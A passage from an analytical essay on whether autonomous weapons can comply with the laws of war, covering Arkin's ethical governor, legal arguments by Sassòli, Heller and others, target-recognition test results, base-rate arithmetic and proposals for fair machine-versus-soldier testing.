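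To tell which is which, the governor uses a set of constraints, C. One part of it, C_forbidden, contains prohibitions, such as the rule against attacking cultural property. The other part, C_obligate, contains instructions to use force, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. The process has six steps:

1. The robot's sensors describe each object as a pair (p, λ). Here p is a category, such as combatant or noncombatant, and λ (lambda) is the system's certainty about it. Before the mission, people set a minimum certainty, τ (tau), for each category. If λ is below τ, the robot may not attack, but it can try to get a better look.
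2. The governor turns the sensor data and mission orders into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone". It works these out afresh each time the robot proposes an action, which should give it some protection against scenario fulfilment.
3. It checks ρ against C_forbidden. If even one prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
4. It checks C_obligate. At least one instruction to use force must apply, so the robot never fires merely because the law allows it to.
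5. It estimates collateral damage. Starting with the most effective weapon, it tries every release position that would destroy the target, rejects those that break a prohibition and keeps the one that causes the least "carnage". If the damage is still too great for the target's importance, it tries a less effective weapon.
6. If it finds no acceptable combination, or if an earlier check has failed, it substitutes the null response. It also notifies the operator and the robot's planning software of the constraint that caused the problem, so that they can make a new plan.

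This design partly answers the objection that an obedient machine would carry out criminal orders. The governor stores the laws of war separately from mission orders, and nobody can change those laws without two-key permission. It would therefore block a commander's order to bomb a hospital. But the design also lets operators override the governor, and a government that wanted to bomb hospitals would control both keys.

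Arkin's team also built a program that gives a robot a computational form of guilt, which changes its later behaviour. He wants to leave out anger, but not all emotions. This guilt may not be able to replace compassion, because it responds to harm the robot has already done.

### A convoy between a hospital and an apartment building

The team tried out the governor in MissionLab, its software for specifying and simulating robot missions. In one scenario, a drone flies along a set route with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. It may attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones. These targets have a military necessity of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

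In one of the zones the drone finds an enemy convoy, with a hospital close by to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The robot's controller proposes an attack. The governor finds no prohibition on attacking the convoy, and it finds an instruction that enemy convoys must be engaged. It then looks for a way to carry out the attack.

In the team's invented figures, a GBU-12 has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and a Hellfire only 20 per cent, so the governor begins with the bomb. It rejects a release position from which the blast would damage the hospital, because the laws of war forbid this. It also rejects positions that would damage the apartment building, because a target of this importance justifies only limited harm. Eventually it finds a position from which the bomb would damage neither building. No position would spare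 everybody, and the governor permits the drone to drop the bomb even though the people in the taxi may die.

The outcome depends heavily on the score of 2. The governor allows no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. The team made up these limits for the demonstration. They are a crude version of the formula that Sassòli wanted states to agree on, and they show how much would depend on who wrote it. A person has to decide that destroying a low-priority convoy is worth the life of a taxi driver, and the software only applies that decision. The program's measure of carnage also differs from the legal test because it counts dead and injured combatants as well as harm to civilians.

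The governor also compares weapons and release positions, but not times to attack. A pilot might wait ten minutes to see whether the convoy drives away from the taxi, and the duty to take feasible precautions could require this. Both Arkin and Sassòli count patience among a robot's main strengths, yet once this program finds an acceptable way to attack now, it does not check whether a later attack would be better.

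In another scenario, the governor blocked an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because they were in a cemetery, which it treated as a cultural landmark. The decision did not depend on whether civilian mourners were present. The same prohibition would not have protected a funeral procession on an ordinary road.

### What the simulation assumed

In both scenarios, the drone had correctly identified its targets before the governor began. Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate identification in the fog of war was a major assumption of the research. The certainty score λ offers some protection, but only if it is reliable. If the vehicles were taking guests to a wedding and the sensors classified them as an enemy convoy with a certainty above τ, the governor would apply all its rules properly and still let the drone bomb the guests.

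When people surrender or are wounded, the algorithm changes their status to noncombatant and sends friendly forces a request to take them prisoner. But someone or something must first recognise that they are hors de combat, and Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), listed such recognition among the "profound technological challenges" still to be resolved.

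The demonstration shows that software can apply some rules of war once it has the relevant facts. Arkin did not claim much more, and described the work as "baby-steps" and a proof of concept. The demonstration did not compare the governor with soldiers in the same situations, so it is not evidence that robots would do better.

### Arkin and Sassòli compared

| | Arkin | Sassòli |
|---|---|---|
| Profession | Roboticist | Professor of international law |
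| Contribution | A design and a prototype | A legal argument that depends on technical assumptions |
| Could machines do better? | He is "convinced" that they can eventually | He "cannot exclude" that engineers could build machines able to comply |
| Proportionality | Software minimises harm and applies a preset limit | States should agree on a formula, and humans must keep the machine informed |
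| If machines do better | There may be a moral duty to use them | He hopes for better respect for the law |
| Meanwhile | A moratorium | Use only against declared hostile forces, where nobody needs to assess proportionality |

In a footnote, Sassòli called Arkin's plea powerful but not always convincing, without explaining his doubts. The problem he himself raised about military advantage would be a good reason for them, because the governor would keep applying a score of 2 after the enemy had changed its plans. Arkin's design includes a link to a military information network, through which a commander might send a new score, but the weapon would then depend on communications.

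Like the supporters whom Heyns described, Arkin went further than Sassòli and argued that armies might be morally obliged to use robots that obeyed the law better than soldiers. Like them, he compared the robots with precision-guided munitions. He thought that Human Rights Watch contradicted itself by calling for a ban on autonomous weapons while wanting armies to use precision-guided munitions in cities. But those munitions already existed, whereas nobody has shown that the robots he has in mind would perform better than soldiers. A duty to use them would also depend on the alternatives, since a remotely piloted weapon might spare as many civilians and keep a person in charge.

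Robots that behave better in each battle could still cause more deaths if they led to more wars. A survey that Arkin's laboratory completed in 2007 found that 69 per cent of participants believed robots would make wars easier to start. The typical respondent was a young, educated man with a positive attitude to technology, so hostility to robots probably does not explain the result. Arkin acknowledges the concern and says he has good answers to it elsewhere. The concern does not affect Sassòli's claim, which is only about compliance during a war.

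Both men would begin with narrow uses. Arkin (2015) proposed specialised missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone. He wanted robots to work alongside soldiers, with a human able to override them, in intense wars between states and not in counterinsurgency. Clearing rooms fits awkwardly on this list because families may be inside. The restriction also weakens his argument from the 2006 survey, his best-known evidence of human failure, because the troops who answered it were fighting an insurgency.

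### A moratorium and the years since

In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow calls Arkin an influential advocate of autonomous weapons. Arkin has said that he does not favour lethal weapons of any sort and hopes that nobody will ever need autonomous ones. In 2013 he supported Heyns's call for a moratorium and told campaigners they would do better to ask for one than a ban. He considered a ban premature and probably unenforceable, and pointed out that Pope Innocent II had banned the crossbow in 1139. But he would not oppose a ban if robots proved unable to reduce civilian casualties.

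By 2015 Arkin was asking for a moratorium on development as well as deployment, "until that goal can be achieved". This is hard to reconcile with the ambitious research programme he wanted in the same article, unless "development" means only preparing weapons for service. Sassòli's advice in 2014 was more permissive. He told the ICRC meeting that most arguments of principle against autonomous weapons either misunderstood IHL or failed once one compared these weapons with other ways of fighting.

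Arkin was still cautious in his chapter for the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2017), writing that research on ethical autonomy was in its very early stages and that battlefield use was "likely a decade or two away". He described the original governor as a prototype, and none of the projects he reviewed had put a governor into a weapon in service. His laboratory had adapted the idea for a small humanoid robot that steps in when relations between a Parkinson's patient and a caregiver start to go wrong, using rules from occupational therapy manuals. The US Naval Postgraduate School was developing a similar system to keep undersea vehicles out of prohibited areas, and researchers in Bristol had tested an "ethical layer" on two small humanoid robots.

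A later essay, *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, calls Arkin's by far the most compelling case for moral gains from autonomous weapons. It also advises readers not to "dawdle" over his architecture, because parts of it are already out of date.

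## Whether machines can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones

Arkin's governor works only if the robot has identified its target correctly, and Sassòli's argument assumes that engineers could one day build a machine that does this as well as a soldier. Noel Sharkey, a professor at the University of Sheffield who spoke at the same ICRC meeting in March 2014, thought this unlikely for the foreseeable future. He listed the minimum that a fully autonomous weapon must be able to do to comply with IHL:

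- distinguish military people and objects from non-military ones
- determine whether a target is legitimate
- make proportionality decisions
- adapt to changing circumstances
- handle unexpected actions by an enemy who adapts
- deal with other autonomous systems that run unknown combat algorithms

After decades of research, automatic target recognition at the time worked only for military objects in uncluttered scenes, such as tanks in the desert and ships at sea. Sharkey reported that it was unreliable in more cluttered places and that armies did not use it there. Telling civilians from combatants, or recognising people who were hors de combat, was considerably harder. Methods for determining whether a target was legitimate were "not even in the pipeline yet".

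Sharkey was describing the technology of 2014. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, raised an objection that depends less on the state of the technology. Suchman (2016) told the CCW states in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* that soldiers always have to interpret a rule in light of their situation. Detecting a human being with a sensor does not settle whether that person is a lawful target. IHL offers programmers little help, because the First Additional Protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Suchman concluded that nobody had a definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into a recognition algorithm.

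Modern software can learn without such a definition, as it does when it learns to recognise cats from labelled photographs. But a person who can label a photograph of a cat may not be able to tell from a photograph whether a man in ordinary clothes is a fighter. Suchman also thought human-level common-sense reasoning appeared "computationally intractable", but AI has improved so much since 2016 that this part of her argument now looks weak. Her demand that supporters of the weapons provide evidence of reliable discrimination, and not just of general progress in AI, is still reasonable.

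### Objects, legal status and deception

People who argue about whether machines can distinguish targets often have different tasks in mind:

- Recognising an object, such as a tank or a rifle.
- Recognising a person's legal status: whether someone is a civilian, a fighter, surrendering or wounded.
- Coping with deception, such as a fighter dressed as a farmer or a tank made of plywood.

Kevin Jon Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that legal status can often be determined by recognising objects and simple behaviour. In a war between states, soldiers may generally attack anyone who wears the enemy's uniform. An enemy surrenders through visible acts, such as laying down his weapon and raising his hands, and his private intentions do not matter. Civilians lose their protection through acts such as firing at soldiers or delivering ammunition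 to the front line, usually regardless of their state of mind.

Heller is right that the law rarely requires mind-reading, but visible signs can be ambiguous. Armies disagree about what a white flag means, and a man carrying a closed crate looks the same whether it holds ammunition or bread. A soldier lying still may be wounded, dead or taking cover.

Heller accepts that humans would sometimes do better than machines. Human Rights Watch imagined a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Heller concedes that a human would be better able to see that the children were playing if the guns looked real and the mother shouted nothing that explained the game. But he thinks such cases are much less common than critics suppose.

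Sharkey warned that enemies would learn to "game" the weapons into striking unintended targets. Heller replies that fighters have posed as civilians for centuries, and would have stopped if human soldiers were good at noticing. Because a robot has no life to lose, it should also be able to wait more easily than a soldier to see whether a man who has raised his hands reaches for his rifle. The law already requires soldiers to treat him as surrendering until his actions show otherwise, whatever they suspect.

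Identical machines share the same weaknesses. If an enemy finds a paint pattern that makes the software mistake a bus for an armoured vehicle, the trick may work on every weapon running that software until engineers fix it. Soldiers can also be tricked, but they do not all make the same mistake at once.

### Tests and field reports from 2025 and 2026

Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of publicly available detection software on military footage that was new to all of the software. The team came from European research institutes and defence companies. They used 3,316 frames from 80 videos, filmed from the air at a military site in France and from the ground near a testing facility in Norway. The footage showed people, cars, tanks and other armoured vehicles, sometimes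 in snow or rain or partly hidden by trees.

The best detector approached an average precision of 30 per cent, both from the air and from the ground. Precision is the share of a detector's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects it finds. A detector that reports only obvious cases has high precision but low recall. Average precision combines precision across different levels of recall, so a score of 30 per cent does not mean that the detector found 30 per cent of the targets.

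Armies could improve on this low score. The detectors had learned from civilian images, and the team concluded that training on military images was still crucial. Larger models also did better than smaller ones, but all of them struggled to detect small objects from the air, and people usually appear small in drone footage.

The test also did not measure distinction, the ability to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, because the team put tanks and buses into a single "vehicle" category and all human beings into a single "person" category. Even a perfect score would have shown only that software can find people and vehicles.

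Results for radar images look much better. According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), recent methods do so well on the classic tests that these leave little room to measure further progress. But good results on clean images may not hold in worse conditions. In *Task-Based Evaluation of Raw Radar Data Compression* (2026), a small classifier identified which of three armoured vehicles appeared in each of 300 radar images with 89.3 per cent accuracy. After heavy compression, which reduces the amount of data sent over a radio link, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, compared with about 33 per cent for random guessing. All three vehicles were military, so the test did not measure how often the classifier would confuse military vehicles with civilian ones.

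Kakissis's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that both sides in the war use AI-powered drones. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI may be taking the lead in battlefield decisions as early as 2027. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("Development can no longer be stopped", 2026) describes growing use of AI terminal guidance and discusses whether dummy targets can fool it. With terminal guidance, a pilot typically chooses the target and software steers the drone over the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. In that case, the pilot has already judged whether the target is lawful to attack, and the software has to keep track of it.

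Reports differ on how much the pilot is still needed. Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. No operator any more") quotes praise for software that spots a target a kilometre away when the pilot may not see it. But UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), an article on navigation without GPS, states that the technology cannot yet fully replace the operator.

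Neither army appears to have published how often its self-guiding drones or its human pilots hit civilians by mistake. Without both figures, nobody can tell from the war whether Sassòli was right. A high hit rate would not show that drones can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, because a drone that accurately hits a civilian car still counts as having hit its target.

### Why 99 per cent accuracy may not be enough

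Even very accurate software can flag many civilians as fighters if fighters are rare. Suppose a town has 10 fighters and 990 civilians, and a system classifies 99 per cent of each group correctly. On average, it flags 99 per cent of the fighters, or 9.9 people, and 1 per cent of the civilians, which is also 9.9 people. A person it flags is therefore as likely to be a civilian as a fighter.

In general, the share of flagged people who are fighters is

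p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c))

where p is the proportion of fighters in the population, s is the share of fighters the system classifies correctly, and c is the share of civilians it classifies correctly. The table keeps s and c at 99 per cent and changes only p.

| Fighters among 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
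| 1 | about 1 | about 10 | 91% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 9 | 8% |
| 500 | 495 | 5 | 1% |

A system that performs well against an army in the field could thus be disastrous in a town with a few insurgents, even if its accuracy stayed the same. In practice, its accuracy would probably fall, because insurgents try to look like civilians.

The same arithmetic applies to a soldier who is right 99 per cent of the time. But a patrol may meet a few dozen people in a day, whereas a group of drones could scan a whole town, and so make many more mistakes at the same error rate.

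Anyone the system flags could be checked again before an attack. If the second check were also 99 per cent accurate, and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would reduce the 10 wrongly flagged civilians to about 0.1 on average. But a second camera might repeat the first one's mistake if, for example, a farmer's spade looked like a rifle.

People also often ignore base rates. Heller describes a scenario from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which a commander learns that three enemy officials are travelling in a white Jeep with a black roof. He sends a drone to destroy such a Jeep without considering that most cars in the area match the description, and the Jeep turns out to be carrying civilians. A programmer could make software account for this, but someone would first have to find out how common such cars were. The software in the scenario did not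 prevent the mistake, since it had indicated that the officials were probably in a Jeep of this kind.

### The evidence on human mistakes

Heller mainly objects that critics compare machines with an idealised human who sees accurately, thinks clearly and controls fear. In his more realistic version of the example of the children with the toy guns, the boys are fifteen and the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and recently saw a friend die. Heller thinks this soldier is very likely to make a serious mistake.

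He supports this with several experiments:

- Joshua Correll and colleagues briefly showed participants pictures of Black and white men holding guns or harmless objects, such as phones and wallets. The participants mistakenly chose to shoot Black men more often than white men.
- Kevin Fleming and colleagues showed American military cadets a face, then a man holding a gun or an ordinary object. The cadets mistook tools for guns more often after seeing a Middle Eastern man in traditional clothing.
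- Jessica Witt and James Brockmole asked students to identify objects in other people's hands. Students who were holding a gun themselves were more likely to see guns than students who were holding a ball.
- Researchers gave operators of the Patriot air-defence system conflicting information about approaching aircraft. The operators made more mistakes when the misleading information came early.

These experiments show what kinds of mistakes people tend to make, but not how often soldiers misidentify people in war. Participants had to decide quickly from images shown briefly, while soldiers sometimes have more time and often have more information. Software can also acquire human prejudices. If the people who label its training images tend to see Middle Eastern men as threatening, it may learn to classify them that way.

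Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, add evidence from real wars. American soldiers in Afghanistan saw a group of people cutting grass in an area where there had been earlier attacks. They were women and girls, but they had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass, so the soldiers thought they were men. The soldiers also mistook the sickles for guns. They killed one of the group and injured four, all aged between six and seventeen. This case is a problem for Suchman's argument, because the soldiers were capable of understanding the situation and still got it wrong. Knowing about the earlier attacks even made the mistake more likely.

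Trabucco and Heller also report that friendly fire caused 24 per cent of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War and destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost. The second figure, 77 per cent, is high partly because the enemy destroyed only eight. It does not show how often American gunners fired at the wrong vehicle, which would require knowing how many times they fired. They also state that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan. This is hard to believe if taken literally, because insurgents killed so many civilians with bombs, and the figure presumably covers a narrower group of incidents.

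This evidence refutes the idea that human soldiers reliably distinguish civilians from fighters, but it does not show that machines would do better. Trabucco and Heller's evidence about machines includes a security system that identifies types of weapon with nearly 95 per cent accuracy as people pass through a doorway or turnstile. Distance and angle are controlled at a doorway but not on a battlefield. Trabucco and Heller acknowledge that current weapons would have trouble recognising objects in dense cities, and that machine judgement lags behind human judgement.

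They therefore call for research in six steps for each rule of IHL. Researchers would identify the mental tasks the rule requires, measure how well machines perform them, and estimate how this will change. They would then measure how well soldiers perform the same tasks, ask whether training could improve this, and map the situations in which soldiers or machines do better.

One of their examples is a civilian truck parked near enemy forces. The attacker must recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that it carries building supplies for civilian use. These tasks need separating because a good camera may be enough to identify sacks of cement, but it cannot show whether the cement is for a school or a bunker.

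### O'Connell's answer

Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at the University of Notre Dame, rejects the argument that machines would comply with the laws of war better than humans. In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, she points out that this argument concerns conduct during a war and ignores the rules on when a state may use force at all. If an autonomous weapon starts a conflict unlawfully, it does not matter that it then attacks only soldiers. This worry is serious for a weapon that patrols a tense border in peacetime, but less so for one that an army launches during a war.

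O'Connell also argues that nobody can predict whom a learning weapon will kill. Its makers might tell it to attack members of the Islamic State group, and it might "learn" to attack anti-government protesters in Iran, because the Iranian government also calls them terrorists and treats them in similar ways. The example applies best to a weapon that keeps learning after launch. Sassòli would also reject such a weapon unless people could limit what it learned to do. Engineers can freeze a system's software before testing it, so that the army uses the same software that was tested, though the system may still behave unexpectedly in a new situation.

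Her last objection, that machines have no conscience, would remain even if engineers made them predictable. O'Connell compares killing by machine to the automated slaughter of cattle. She believes that respect for human dignity requires a person to be present at any decision to take a life. Eggert (2022) makes a different moral argument in *Handle With Care*. IHL lets soldiers kill some people who have done nothing to deserve it, partly because soldiers act under pressure and with little information. Eggert argues that this reason does not apply to robots, so even a robot that never broke the law could kill wrongly on a massive scale. Better recognition software would not answer either objection, but neither shows that machines would break IHL more often than soldiers do.

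### A fair comparison

Testing whether machines distinguish lawful targets better than soldiers do would require scenes in which the testers know everyone's status. Actors could play farmers, fighters, wounded soldiers and people trying to surrender, without the machine or the soldiers being tested knowing who plays which role. The scenes should be new to the software, as they were in the test by Liezenga and colleagues, and should contain a realistic proportion of civilians. Conroy has similarly called for tests before deployment that include factors relevant to international humanitarian law.

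A fair test would give soldiers and machines the same scenes and the same information. If only the machine has a thermal camera, the test may only show that thermal cameras are useful. The soldiers should include remote drone operators, who are also out of danger. Testing only rested soldiers in a quiet room would be unfair too. Testers can add noise, heat and lack of sleep, but they cannot ethically make people fear for their lives, so the results would probably still overstate how well soldiers perform in combat.

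The testers must count both attacks on protected people and failures to recognise lawful targets, because a machine that never fires would attack no protected people, but no army would use it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) examines the decisions of language models in military simulations and measures the average number of strikes on purely civilian targets in each. For a fair comparison, testers would also need to know how many civilian targets there were and how many lawful ones the system missed. They could then adjust the machine until it recognised as many fighters as the soldiers did, and compare how many civilians each attacked.

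To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system wrongly attacks fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilians, testers would need about 3,000 independent encounters with civilians without a mistake. They would also have to report results for deserts, villages and markets separately, because Sassòli's comparison with the average soldier applies to each attack.

Finally, the test needs an enemy who adapts. After each of several rounds, a team playing the enemy should study the mistakes of both sides and change its disguises and decoys. The engineers and soldiers should also have a chance to learn between rounds. Repeated rounds would show whether a machine's advantage lasts once the enemy knows how it works, though Suchman is right that no simulation can guarantee reliability in a real war.
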